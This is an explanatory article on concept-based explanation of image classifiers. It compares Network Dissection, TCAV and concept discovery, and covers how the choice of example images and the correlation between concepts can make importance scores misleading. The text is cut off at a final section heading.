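# User-defined concept vectors and automated concept discovery in explaining image classifiers

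## Two ways to find a concept inside an image classifier

Concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network has learned in terms of properties people recognise, such as "striped" or "wheel", rather than pixels. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, and from 2017 on it followed two routes. Some researchers start with a property that a person has named and test whether the classifier's output responds to it. Others use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the numbers inside the network, and people then work out what those patterns represent.

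### What the classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. In this literature the list usually comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reports that ImageNet's most widely used version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images.

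An image classifier passes a picture through layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations. ResNet-50, a common classifier, takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its last block before the output produces a coarse 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, one per channel. A "neuron" (or "unit") is one of these channels, read across the whole grid. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), flattens the grid into one vector of width × height × channels entries. For this block of ResNet-50, the vector has 100,352 entries, so each photograph becomes a point in a 100,352-dimensional space, called the activation space.

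The number that comes out for class *k* is the class score, or logit, written $h_k(x)$ for a picture $x$. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{\exp h_k(x)}{\sum_j \exp h_j(x)}$$

Explanation methods mostly use a class's score rather than its probability. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of "zebra" can rise just because the score for "horse" fell, whereas the zebra score concerns only zebras.

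The gradient of a class score lists how fast the score changes when each input number changes a little and the rest stay fixed. Close to a given picture $x_0$ it gives a straight-line approximation to a function that is otherwise very far from straight:

$$h_k(x) \approx h_k(x_0) + \nabla h_k(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Differentiating the score with respect to a layer's activations instead of the pixels gives a vector in activation space, with one entry for each activation. Concept-based methods use this vector heavily.

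### Why a direction can stand for a property

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. A probe for the label "striped" computes $w \cdot a + b$ for an activation vector $a$ and returns "striped" when the result is positive. The result depends only on how far $a$ lies along $w$, so $w$ is a direction in activation space along which the probe rates images as more striped. A single neuron is the special case where $w$ is nonzero in only one channel.

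There is reason to expect such a direction for the classes themselves, at least late in the network. The output layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations that feed it to become separable by a flat boundary. Alain and Bengio point out that any such separability in earlier layers is a by-product. In their measurements on ResNet-50, probes for the ImageNet classes got 94% of validation images wrong after the first block and 31% wrong after the last, and the error fell at every block but one. However, the network was not trained to separate striped things from plain ones, so whether a good direction exists for a property outside the class list has to be tested. Later researchers have also tried curved boundaries, which make the result somewhat harder for a person to interpret.

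The probing experiments also contain two warnings that matter a good deal for everything built on them. One comes from a small network for handwritten digits. Before any training at all, with random weights in every layer, the probe error on test images already fell from 8% at the input to 2% further in. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available at a layer, which is weaker than showing that the network learned it, and weaker again than showing that the class score depends on it. (No layer can add information about the picture that its predecessor lacked. Layers only change how easy the information is to read off.)

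The other warning, from Alain and Bengio, is that a probe with too many inputs could simply fit its training examples, which would make the measurement meaningless. In a space of *m* dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to *m* + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points have no special alignment. With 100,352 dimensions and a few dozen photographs, a probe can therefore separate a random half of the photographs from the rest as well as it can separate the striped ones.

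### What saliency maps leave out

Before concept-based methods, the usual way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, which shows which pixels most affect the class score. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, take its absolute value, keep the largest of the three colour channels and draw the result as a heat map. The maps carry information about where objects are. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, a procedure based on them drew boxes around objects with a 46.4% error rate, though the network had trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which was not limited to image labels in training, had an error rate of 29.9%.

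But knowing which part of an image affected the score often doesn't explain which property mattered. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises cars partly by the highway behind them, which works as long as cars and highways appear together in the photographs. A saliency map might highlight the road, but it would not show whether the grey surface, the lane markings or the flat horizon raised the score, and a second photograph might produce a different map. Kim and colleagues give a similar example with cats. If the ears are brighter in one map than in another, it is unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". A person has to inspect many maps and guess the general rule, and cannot use the maps to test a property they choose.

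They also tested whether people can read saliency maps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each image. For some networks the caption always matched the picture, and for others it was often a random word. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed approximately whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then looked at images and their saliency maps, from the networks with the least and most caption noise, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and people who were wrong were about as confident as people who were right.

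That is strong evidence against relying on these maps, which came from two methods more refined than the plain gradient, but it is not evidence that people do better with concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that users almost always answered correctly when they saw TCAV scores. According to the original paper, however, participants saw only saliency maps, and the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the truth themselves.

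### Network Dissection and its label list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied named properties rather than places in a picture. They looked for neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as lamps. Doing this automatically required pictures with the lamps already marked, so they merged five existing datasets into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including eleven colour names and hundreds of objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

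The procedure runs every Broden image through the network and treats each neuron as if it were trying to outline each concept.

1. For neuron *k*, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the neuron's coarse activation grid to the size of the picture and mark the region $M_k$ where it exceeds that level.
3. Compare $M_k$ with the labelled region $L_c$ for concept *c*, adding up over the images:

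$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A neuron counts as a detector for a concept when this overlap exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the neuron is labelled with the one that overlaps most. This threshold is loose, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors and not the ranking of networks.

Earlier work had suggested that a single neuron is no more meaningful than a random mixture of neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an older classifier, by rotating the activation space of its last convolutional layer, which replaced the 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So single neurons match concepts better than random directions do. The test did not cover directions deliberately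 fitted to a concept, and Bau and colleagues note that a concept often lines up with a combination of several neurons. Supervised methods soon began to use such combinations. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes a vector with a weight for every neuron as the standard representation by now.

Network Dissection can only label neurons with concepts in Broden, so a neuron that responds perfectly to anything else gets a poor score, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation showed when they asked human raters whether a label described the image patches that activated a neuron most. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden had too few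 colour and texture labels to describe what those neurons detect. Sometimes both labels are defensible, as with one neuron that people labelled "windows" and the procedure labelled "chequered". Even with more labels, Network Dissection would not show how much a lamp detector matters for the class "bedroom", because its calculation doesn't use the class score.

### Name it first, or find it first

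Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept. Lee and colleagues collect several definitions and, by default, count anything that natural language can describe as a concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) decline to define the term precisely, but they want a concept's examples to be meaningful on their own, resemble one another, and matter for the class. Across this research, a concept is a property that people can recognise and that helps to explain the model's behaviour.

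The two routes differ in where that property comes from. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the difference in terms of supervision. In the supervised case, a person defines the concept in advance through sample data, and a method then looks for it in the network. In the unsupervised case, called "concept discovery", a method searches the activations for candidate concepts without using concept labels. "Unsupervised" refers only to concept labels here. The classifier itself learned from class labels in both cases, and Ghorbani and colleagues begin by gathering images of a single class.

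Both approaches analyze a trained network without changing it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a different approach, which changes the network so that it first predicts a set of human-specified concepts from the image and then computes its final prediction from those concepts alone.

Someone who suspects the car classifier of relying on highways can collect pictures of empty highways, fit a direction to them and measure whether the "car" score rises along it. This user-defined approach lets people test any concept they can illustrate, even if it doesn't appear in Broden or the training labels. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the space of possible concepts has no limit and that people may test the wrong ones, so a fault that no one suspects goes undetected. A discovery method could return a cluster of road surfaces from the car photographs even if nobody had thought of highways.

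However, it would return them without a name. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for language models, breaks the usual discovery procedure into four steps: collect activations, learn concepts from them, attach human-readable labels, and estimate how much each concept contributes to the output. Lee and colleagues stress that the labelling still takes manual effort. Discovery moves human judgement from the start of the process to later, and the patterns it finds may not match anything a person can name.

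| | User-defined concept | Concept discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs as input** | A trained classifier, example images of a named concept, contrasting images (usually random) and images of the class under study | A trained classifier and a set of images, often all from one class; no concept labels |
| **Returns** | A direction in activation space and a score for how the class responds to it | Groups of image pieces, or directions in activation space, usually ranked by importance and without names |
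| **Question it answers** | Does the class score respond to this property? | Which recurring patterns are in the activations, and which of them matter for the class? |

The methods appeared in roughly this order:

- **2017:** Bau and colleagues publish Network Dissection, and Kim and colleagues post the first version of TCAV.
- **2018:** TCAV appears in its published form. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec also represents concepts by weighted combinations of neurons.
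- **2019:** Ghorbani and colleagues introduce ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which discovers concepts and then ranks them with the TCAV score.
- **2020:** Concept bottleneck models give the "build it in" approach its present name, though *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea back to attribute-based classifiers of 2009.
- **2021:** Zhang and colleagues discover concepts by matrix factorisation.
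- **2023:** Fel and colleagues extend the factorisation work with a method called CRAFT, while researchers studying language models take up sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large set of directions.
- **2025:** Poché and colleagues release their library with 15 ways of defining concepts. All of them belong to the discovery side, and the library's authors list concept activation vectors as "planned for later".

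## How TCAV turns example images into an importance score

TCAV lets a person test a suspicion such as "this network recognises zebras partly by their stripes". The person supplies pictures of stripes, and the procedure returns a number between 0 and 1 for the class "zebra". Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, but the software needs access to the activations and gradients inside the network.

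### From example images to a direction

The procedure begins by finding a direction for the concept, and zebras play no part in this.

1. The user gathers a concept set, for instance photographs of striped objects.
2. The user gathers a negative set, usually random photographs.
3. The software runs both sets through the network as far as one chosen layer and records the activations there.
4. It trains a linear classifier on those activations to tell the two sets apart.
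5. It takes the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side, and scales it to length 1. This vector is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

The classifier is a linear probe, so its boundary lies where $w \cdot a + b = 0$ and the CAV is $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$. A step along $v$ raises the classifier's output more than a step of the same length in any other direction, while a step parallel to the boundary leaves it unchanged. "More striped" means only a larger value along $v$. The same CAV can be used to test zebras, tigers or any other class.

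The example images don't have to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues took some from labelled collections, including Broden and a database of faces, and others from an image search engine. For one test they used only 30 pictures per concept. With so few pictures in so many dimensions, the classifier's accuracy on its own training images is nearly useless as a check.

They therefore measured the classifiers' accuracy on held-out images, layer by layer. Classifiers for colours did well throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in the later layers. This fits the usual picture, in which early layers detect edges and colours and later layers combine them.

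As a further check, Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the concept set wore suits. They take this as evidence that CAVs capture what people intend, but it also suggests that a CAV captures whatever else the example images have in common.

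*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to get the vector besides training a classifier. The simplest is to subtract the average activation of the negative set from the average activation of the concept set.

### From a direction to a score

The chosen layer *l* splits the network into two functions. The first, $f_l$, turns an image into activations, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the score for class *k*. The conceptual sensitivity of an image $x$ is the rate at which the class score changes when its activations move along the CAV $v$:

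$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The middle expression is the change in the zebra score when the activations move a tiny distance towards "striped", divided by that distance. The expression on the right gives the same number without moving the activations. It is the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the class score at that layer. Neither calculation changes the image's pixels.

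To describe a whole class, the software repeats this for every image in a set $X_k$ of images with that label and reports the share with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A layer with just two activations is enough for an example. Suppose the classifier's boundary is the line $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 = 5$. The CAV is then (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Suppose also that there are four zebra photographs, with the following gradients of the zebra score:

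| Photograph | Gradient | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 | No |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score discards the size of each sensitivity. If photograph B had a sensitivity of −20 instead of −0.2, the average sensitivity over the four photographs would fall from 0.875 to about −4.1, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Yet a small rise in B's sensitivity, from −0.2 to 0.01, would raise the score to 1.

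In the usual interpretation, given in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means that the concept shifts images towards the class, a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect, and a low score means that it has a strong negative effect. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean the effect is strong, since a score of 0 can come from sensitivities that are all negative but negligible. It can even come from sensitivities of exactly zero, because the formula counts only positive values.

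Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a measure could take size into account. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this by replacing the count with the raw sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues keep the count, but each image contributes $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$ instead of 0 or 1. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the four photographs above score about 0.75, and the trivial change to B raises the score only to 0.77.

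Their main reason for the change is statistical. A CAV depends on which images the user happened to collect, so the sensitivity of any photograph varies from one collection to the next. Schnoor and colleagues model it as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of example images. The chance of a positive sign is then

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

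If the concept has any real effect in this model, the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the number of images $N$ grows. But if $\mu = 0$, the probability is one half for every $N$, so collecting more images makes the CAV more stable but leaves each vote random. This mainly affects borderline concepts. In tests on ten attributes and ten species from a bird dataset, the soft score and the ordinary one ranked the concepts almost identically.

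After its last block, ResNet-50 only averages the 7 by 7 grid of activations and applies a linear layer, as Mucsányi and colleagues describe. The gradient of a class score with respect to those activations is therefore the same for every photograph, and so is the sensitivity. With a single CAV, the TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. A score of 1 there means only that one dot product was positive, even if the score was computed from a thousand zebra photographs.

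### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on two widely used ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the results were predictable. "Striped" scored highest among the textures for zebras, "red" mattered for fire engines, and "Siberian husky" mattered for dogsleds. For most of these comparisons, they contrasted related concepts with one another instead of with random images, and they dropped concepts whose scores failed a significance test. Such predictable results are a reasonable sanity check but can't show much more, because a method that simply returned people's associations would also produce them.

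Earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activated a network's dumbbell output, and these showed dumbbells with an arm attached. Using 30 search-engine images for each concept, TCAV gave "arms" a higher score for the dumbbell class than the other concepts. Both techniques suggest that the network mistakenly associates arms with dumbbells, which is plausible because many photographs of dumbbells show somebody lifting them.

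The classifiers also responded to gender and race, although neither classifier had classes for them. The concept "female" scored high for the class "apron", and the scores for "ping-pong ball" differed by the race of the people in the concept set, which agreed with an earlier qualitative finding. Race had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, whereas textures affected the score from earlier layers onward.

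TCAV scores are easy to over-interpret. Mucsányi and colleagues note that both red and green mattered for fire engines, which they interpret as a strong geographical bias towards countries with red and green fire engines. They may be right, but they tested only colours, and a bias towards particular countries would need a separate test.

#### Captions as a known answer

Nobody knows how much a network really relies on stripes in ordinary photographs, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, where they could estimate a network's reliance on a concept. They trained four networks on images with captions of differing reliability and used accuracy on caption-free pictures as the approximate ground truth.

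For each class, they then made one CAV from the pictures and another from the captions. For the caption CAV, they randomly shuffled the pixels outside the caption, so that the printed word was almost the only thing the examples had in common.

All four networks recognised cabs well without captions and had high TCAV scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the score for the picture concept rose with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the ground truth.

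The result is encouraging, though the test is small and its ground truth is indirect. Accuracy without captions measures whether the picture is enough on its own, but not how much a network relies on the picture and the caption when both are present. A network that had learned both equally well would look the same on this test as one that ignored captions.

The saliency maps that people read barely better than chance came from these same networks. Participants saw two kinds of map, and whenever one kind led them to the right answer, the other kind did not. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which kind to trust.

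#### Grading eye disease

In the medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign a grade by looking for particular signs, so Kim and colleagues tested those signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

At grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, however, one kind of aneurysm scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's known tendency to misgrade mild cases as grade 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

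Comparing the network's grades with the doctors' grades would reveal the error without TCAV, which offered a possible but incomplete reason for it. The TCAV score for grade 1 measures whether the sign raises the grade 1 score, which on its own would make grade 1 *more* likely. To turn a 1 into a 2, the sign has to raise the grade 2 score by more than the grade 1 score. TCAV can't establish that by counting, separately for each grade, how often the sign raises the score.

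In all these experiments, somebody had to think of the concept before TCAV could test it. The expert knew which signs to look for, and earlier pictures had suggested arms as a concept. Mucsányi and colleagues list the effort of assembling a concept set for every idea as one of the method's drawbacks. In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues propose identifying concepts automatically as future work.

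### Decodable, sensitive or used

Three different claims about stripes and zebras are easily confused:

- **Decodable:** a classifier can tell from the layer's activations whether an image is striped.
- **Sensitive:** the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly along the "striped" direction.
- **Used:** the zebra score depends on the stripes, so that it would change if the stripes disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

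The accuracy of the CAV's classifier is evidence that a concept is decodable, and the TCAV score measures how often the model's sensitivity to that concept is positive. Neither number establishes whether the model uses the concept, which is what people usually want to know. Researchers describe the score differently. Schnoor and colleagues write that TCAV addresses whether the model uses a concept for its prediction, while *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) groups CAVs with linear probes as methods that measure only whether a concept is decodable.

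Models often don't use concepts that can be decoded from their activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A TCAV score is better evidence of use than a probe is, because its formula includes the class score. If the later layers didn't use the CAV direction at all, every sensitivity would be zero.

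The gap between sensitive and used is harder to see, and the best evidence for it comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. (Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is one of them.) They define the causal effect of a concept as the average change in the classifier's output when someone adds the concept to an image and alters nothing else:

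$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

The *do* marks an intervention, which means putting the concept into the image rather than selecting images that already contain it, since those images may also differ in other ways.

Interventions are difficult with real photographs, so the experiments used images in which the concept could be controlled. One dataset contained pictures of a single bar, with the bar's orientation as the class and its colour, red or green, as the concept. Another was made by pasting an object from one photograph into scenes of bathrooms and showers. Varying how often the concept appeared with each class produced networks that relied on it to different degrees. The concept's true effect could then be measured by recolouring the bar or removing the object.

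| Concept and classes | How often the concept appears in each class | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red; horizontal or vertical bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object; bathroom or shower | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
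| | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The last two columns measure different things, a share of images and a change in output, so 0.94 beside 0.33 is not an error in itself. But the scores barely distinguish a moderate effect from a large one, as one would expect from a measure that ignores size. The first row is a more serious problem, because colour had no effect on that network and still scored well above the neutral 0.5. In another case, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, but its TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

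Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class made TCAV's scores misleading. The two-activation example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation tracks orientation, the second tracks colour, and the class score depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0) for every image. If most of the green bars in the concept set are also vertical, the classifier can use both activations to separate the sets, and the CAV for "green" might be (0.6, 0.8), which partly represents "vertical". The sensitivity along this direction is correctly calculated as 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. However, changing only the colour would move the activations along (0, 1), where the sensitivity is zero.

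This may also explain why TCAV did well in the caption experiment. Kim and colleagues had shuffled the pixels around the captions, which removed the pictures that would otherwise have appeared with the words.

Rane and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic setting. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artefact, the visible edge of a microscope lens, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. Then they added the artefact to test images, more often to melanomas than to other lesions, and measured how much importance several methods assigned to it. Two scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout, and the score from a linear probe rose as the artefact and melanoma became more closely correlated. Their own method, which divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the diagnosis, attributed less than 1% of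 the variation to the artefact in the last two layers. The method is still observational, and they recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

Sensitivity can also miss a concept that the network uses, because a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to each image's activations. Suppose the zebra score rises with the amount of striping up to some level and then stays flat. Most zebra photographs would lie on the flat part, so the TCAV score would be low even though removing the stripes would make the zebra score drop sharply.

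Sensitivity can still be a useful clue. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a test on a language model with a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into smaller components, then ranked the components by how well they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for components that only matched the probe and 1% for random ones. The gradient therefore helped identify components that affected the output in that model, but the researchers had to remove them to confirm the effect.

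## How the choice of examples changes the concept that is tested

A user calls a vector "striped" because the concept set contains striped things, but TCAV doesn't use that name to compute the vector. It takes activations from the concept set and a negative set and returns a direction that separates them, so the concept depends as much on the negative set as on the concept set. If the striped pictures also differ from the negative set in colour, lighting or background, the direction reflects those differences as well.

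### Striped, red or both

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for stripes and one for redness, each equal to 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. A user collects striped pictures that are all red and contrasts them with pictures that have neither stripes nor red. The average activations are (1, 1) for the first set and (0, 0) for the second. Subtracting the second average from the first and scaling the result to length 1 gives the CAV (0.71, 0.71).

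Now suppose the score for "fire engine" depends only on redness, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph. The sensitivity to "striped" is then always 0.71 and the TCAV score is 1, although stripes have no effect on the class. If the user keeps the same network and striped pictures but switches to negatives that are plain and equally red, the average of the negatives is (0, 1), the CAV becomes (1, 0) and the sensitivity drops to 0.

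| Red pictures in the concept set | Red pictures in the negative set | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1 |
| All | 90% | (1.00, 0.10) | 0.10 | 1 |
| All | All | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | All | (1.00, −0.10) | −0.10 | 0 |

Roughly matching the colours isn't enough in this example, because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, and a small imbalance still determines that sign. The soft score that Schnoor and colleagues proposed would change more gradually, from 0.76 in the top row to 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46. In a real network, sensitivities also vary between photographs, so a slight imbalance would usually shift the score without fully determining it.

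Kim and colleagues offered a partial remedy in the original paper, the relative CAV. They had noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often produce overlapping CAVs. To build a relative CAV, the user contrasts one concept with others instead of with random pictures, for example striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. Anything the sets have in common, such as the look of close-up fabric photographs, then no longer affects the vector. But colour still does if the striped fabrics are mostly red and the dotted ones mostly blue.

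A relative CAV also changes what is tested, from the effect of one concept to the difference between the effects of two. If CAVs are computed as differences of means and not scaled to length 1, the sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted" equals the sensitivity to "striped" minus the sensitivity to "dotted". If these were −1 and −3 for every image, the relative sensitivity would be +2 and the TCAV score would be 1, even though stripes lower the class score. A high relative score therefore means only that stripes raise the class score more, or lower it less, than dots do.

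### The same concept from two datasets

How much this matters in practice depends on how much real image collections differ. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden, so researchers had often used them together.

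The explanations differed between the two datasets for every method tested. The simplest method predicts the network's output from a list of the objects in the picture. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, whereas with Pascal they were plaything and road. In Network Dissection, about half of 123 neurons received a very different label (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Both labels could be correct if a neuron responds to two things, but only seven of the 69 neurons passed the usual overlap threshold for both.

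For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that appeared in at least 1% of the images. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table). It reached 0.27 for "ceiling" and was slightly below zero for "rock". This layer has 512 channels, and the similarity of two random directions in a layer that size typically falls within about 0.09 of zero, so most of these pairs were barely more alike than random directions.

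Yet the probes worked well. Given one picture with the concept and one without, they ranked the one with the concept higher 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Each probe had learned something that identified the concept within its own dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' content is the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show whole bedrooms. A "bed" vector from Pascal might therefore partly represent sleeping animals.

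They also estimated the upper limit on how well each probe dataset could explain the network by retraining only the network's last layer, on images from that dataset, to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation restricted to labelled concepts should do no better, because this layer had access to all the features that feed the output. They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, though they admit that few datasets with concept labels exist.

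### Whether different vectors give different scores

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared CAVs, not TCAV scores, and two dissimilar CAVs can still give the same score because the sensitivity depends only on how each CAV lines up with the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 1), the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 but give the same sensitivity. Similar CAVs can also give different scores. The CAVs in the second and fourth rows of the table above have a similarity of 0.98, but one gives a TCAV score of 1 and the other a score of 0.

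Some evidence suggests that TCAV scores can be more stable than the vectors used to calculate them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for "dog" with several methods and calculated TCAV scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every method gave scores of around 0.7 for the dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes, and the scores from different methods rose and fell together across classes. However, all the vectors were fitted to Broden images, so the experiment did not test whether scores change with the source of the examples.

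The low similarities are good evidence that the "bed" vectors from the two datasets point in different directions, but they don't measure how often the two vectors would lead a user to different conclusions. Measuring this would require computing the scores for the same classes with both sets of vectors and counting the disagreements.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

A probe dataset also limits which concepts a user can test, and many of the available concepts may make poor explanations. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. This assumption is less plausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms.

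Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the assumption by training linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on activations from an ImageNet network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common labels could be compared. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger for a dataset of bird species, at 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

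They then looked at ten scene classes and the five concepts that another method ranked most important for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

This comparison favours the scene classes over the concepts, because all the network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers had to use activations from the finished network. Some concepts also had little more than ten positive examples. A network could also use a concept that it detects unreliably, as weak evidence alongside many other features. The result is therefore a reason to distrust explanations that rely on screen doors, but the network may still use them.

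Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle, since Network Dissection uses 1,197. They recruited 125 people online and showed some of them photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked the concepts they could see and then guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of a list of concepts.

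| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows the class that scored highest based on the concepts people had marked. The accuracies varied widely between participants, so concepts had little or no advantage over examples. When people chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

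Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, which rests mainly on those preferences. Participants already recognised concepts less well with 16 than with 8, and none had to recognise more than 32. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts, so the limit may not apply to a user who tests a few TCAV scores one at a time.

### An accurate probe for the wrong thing

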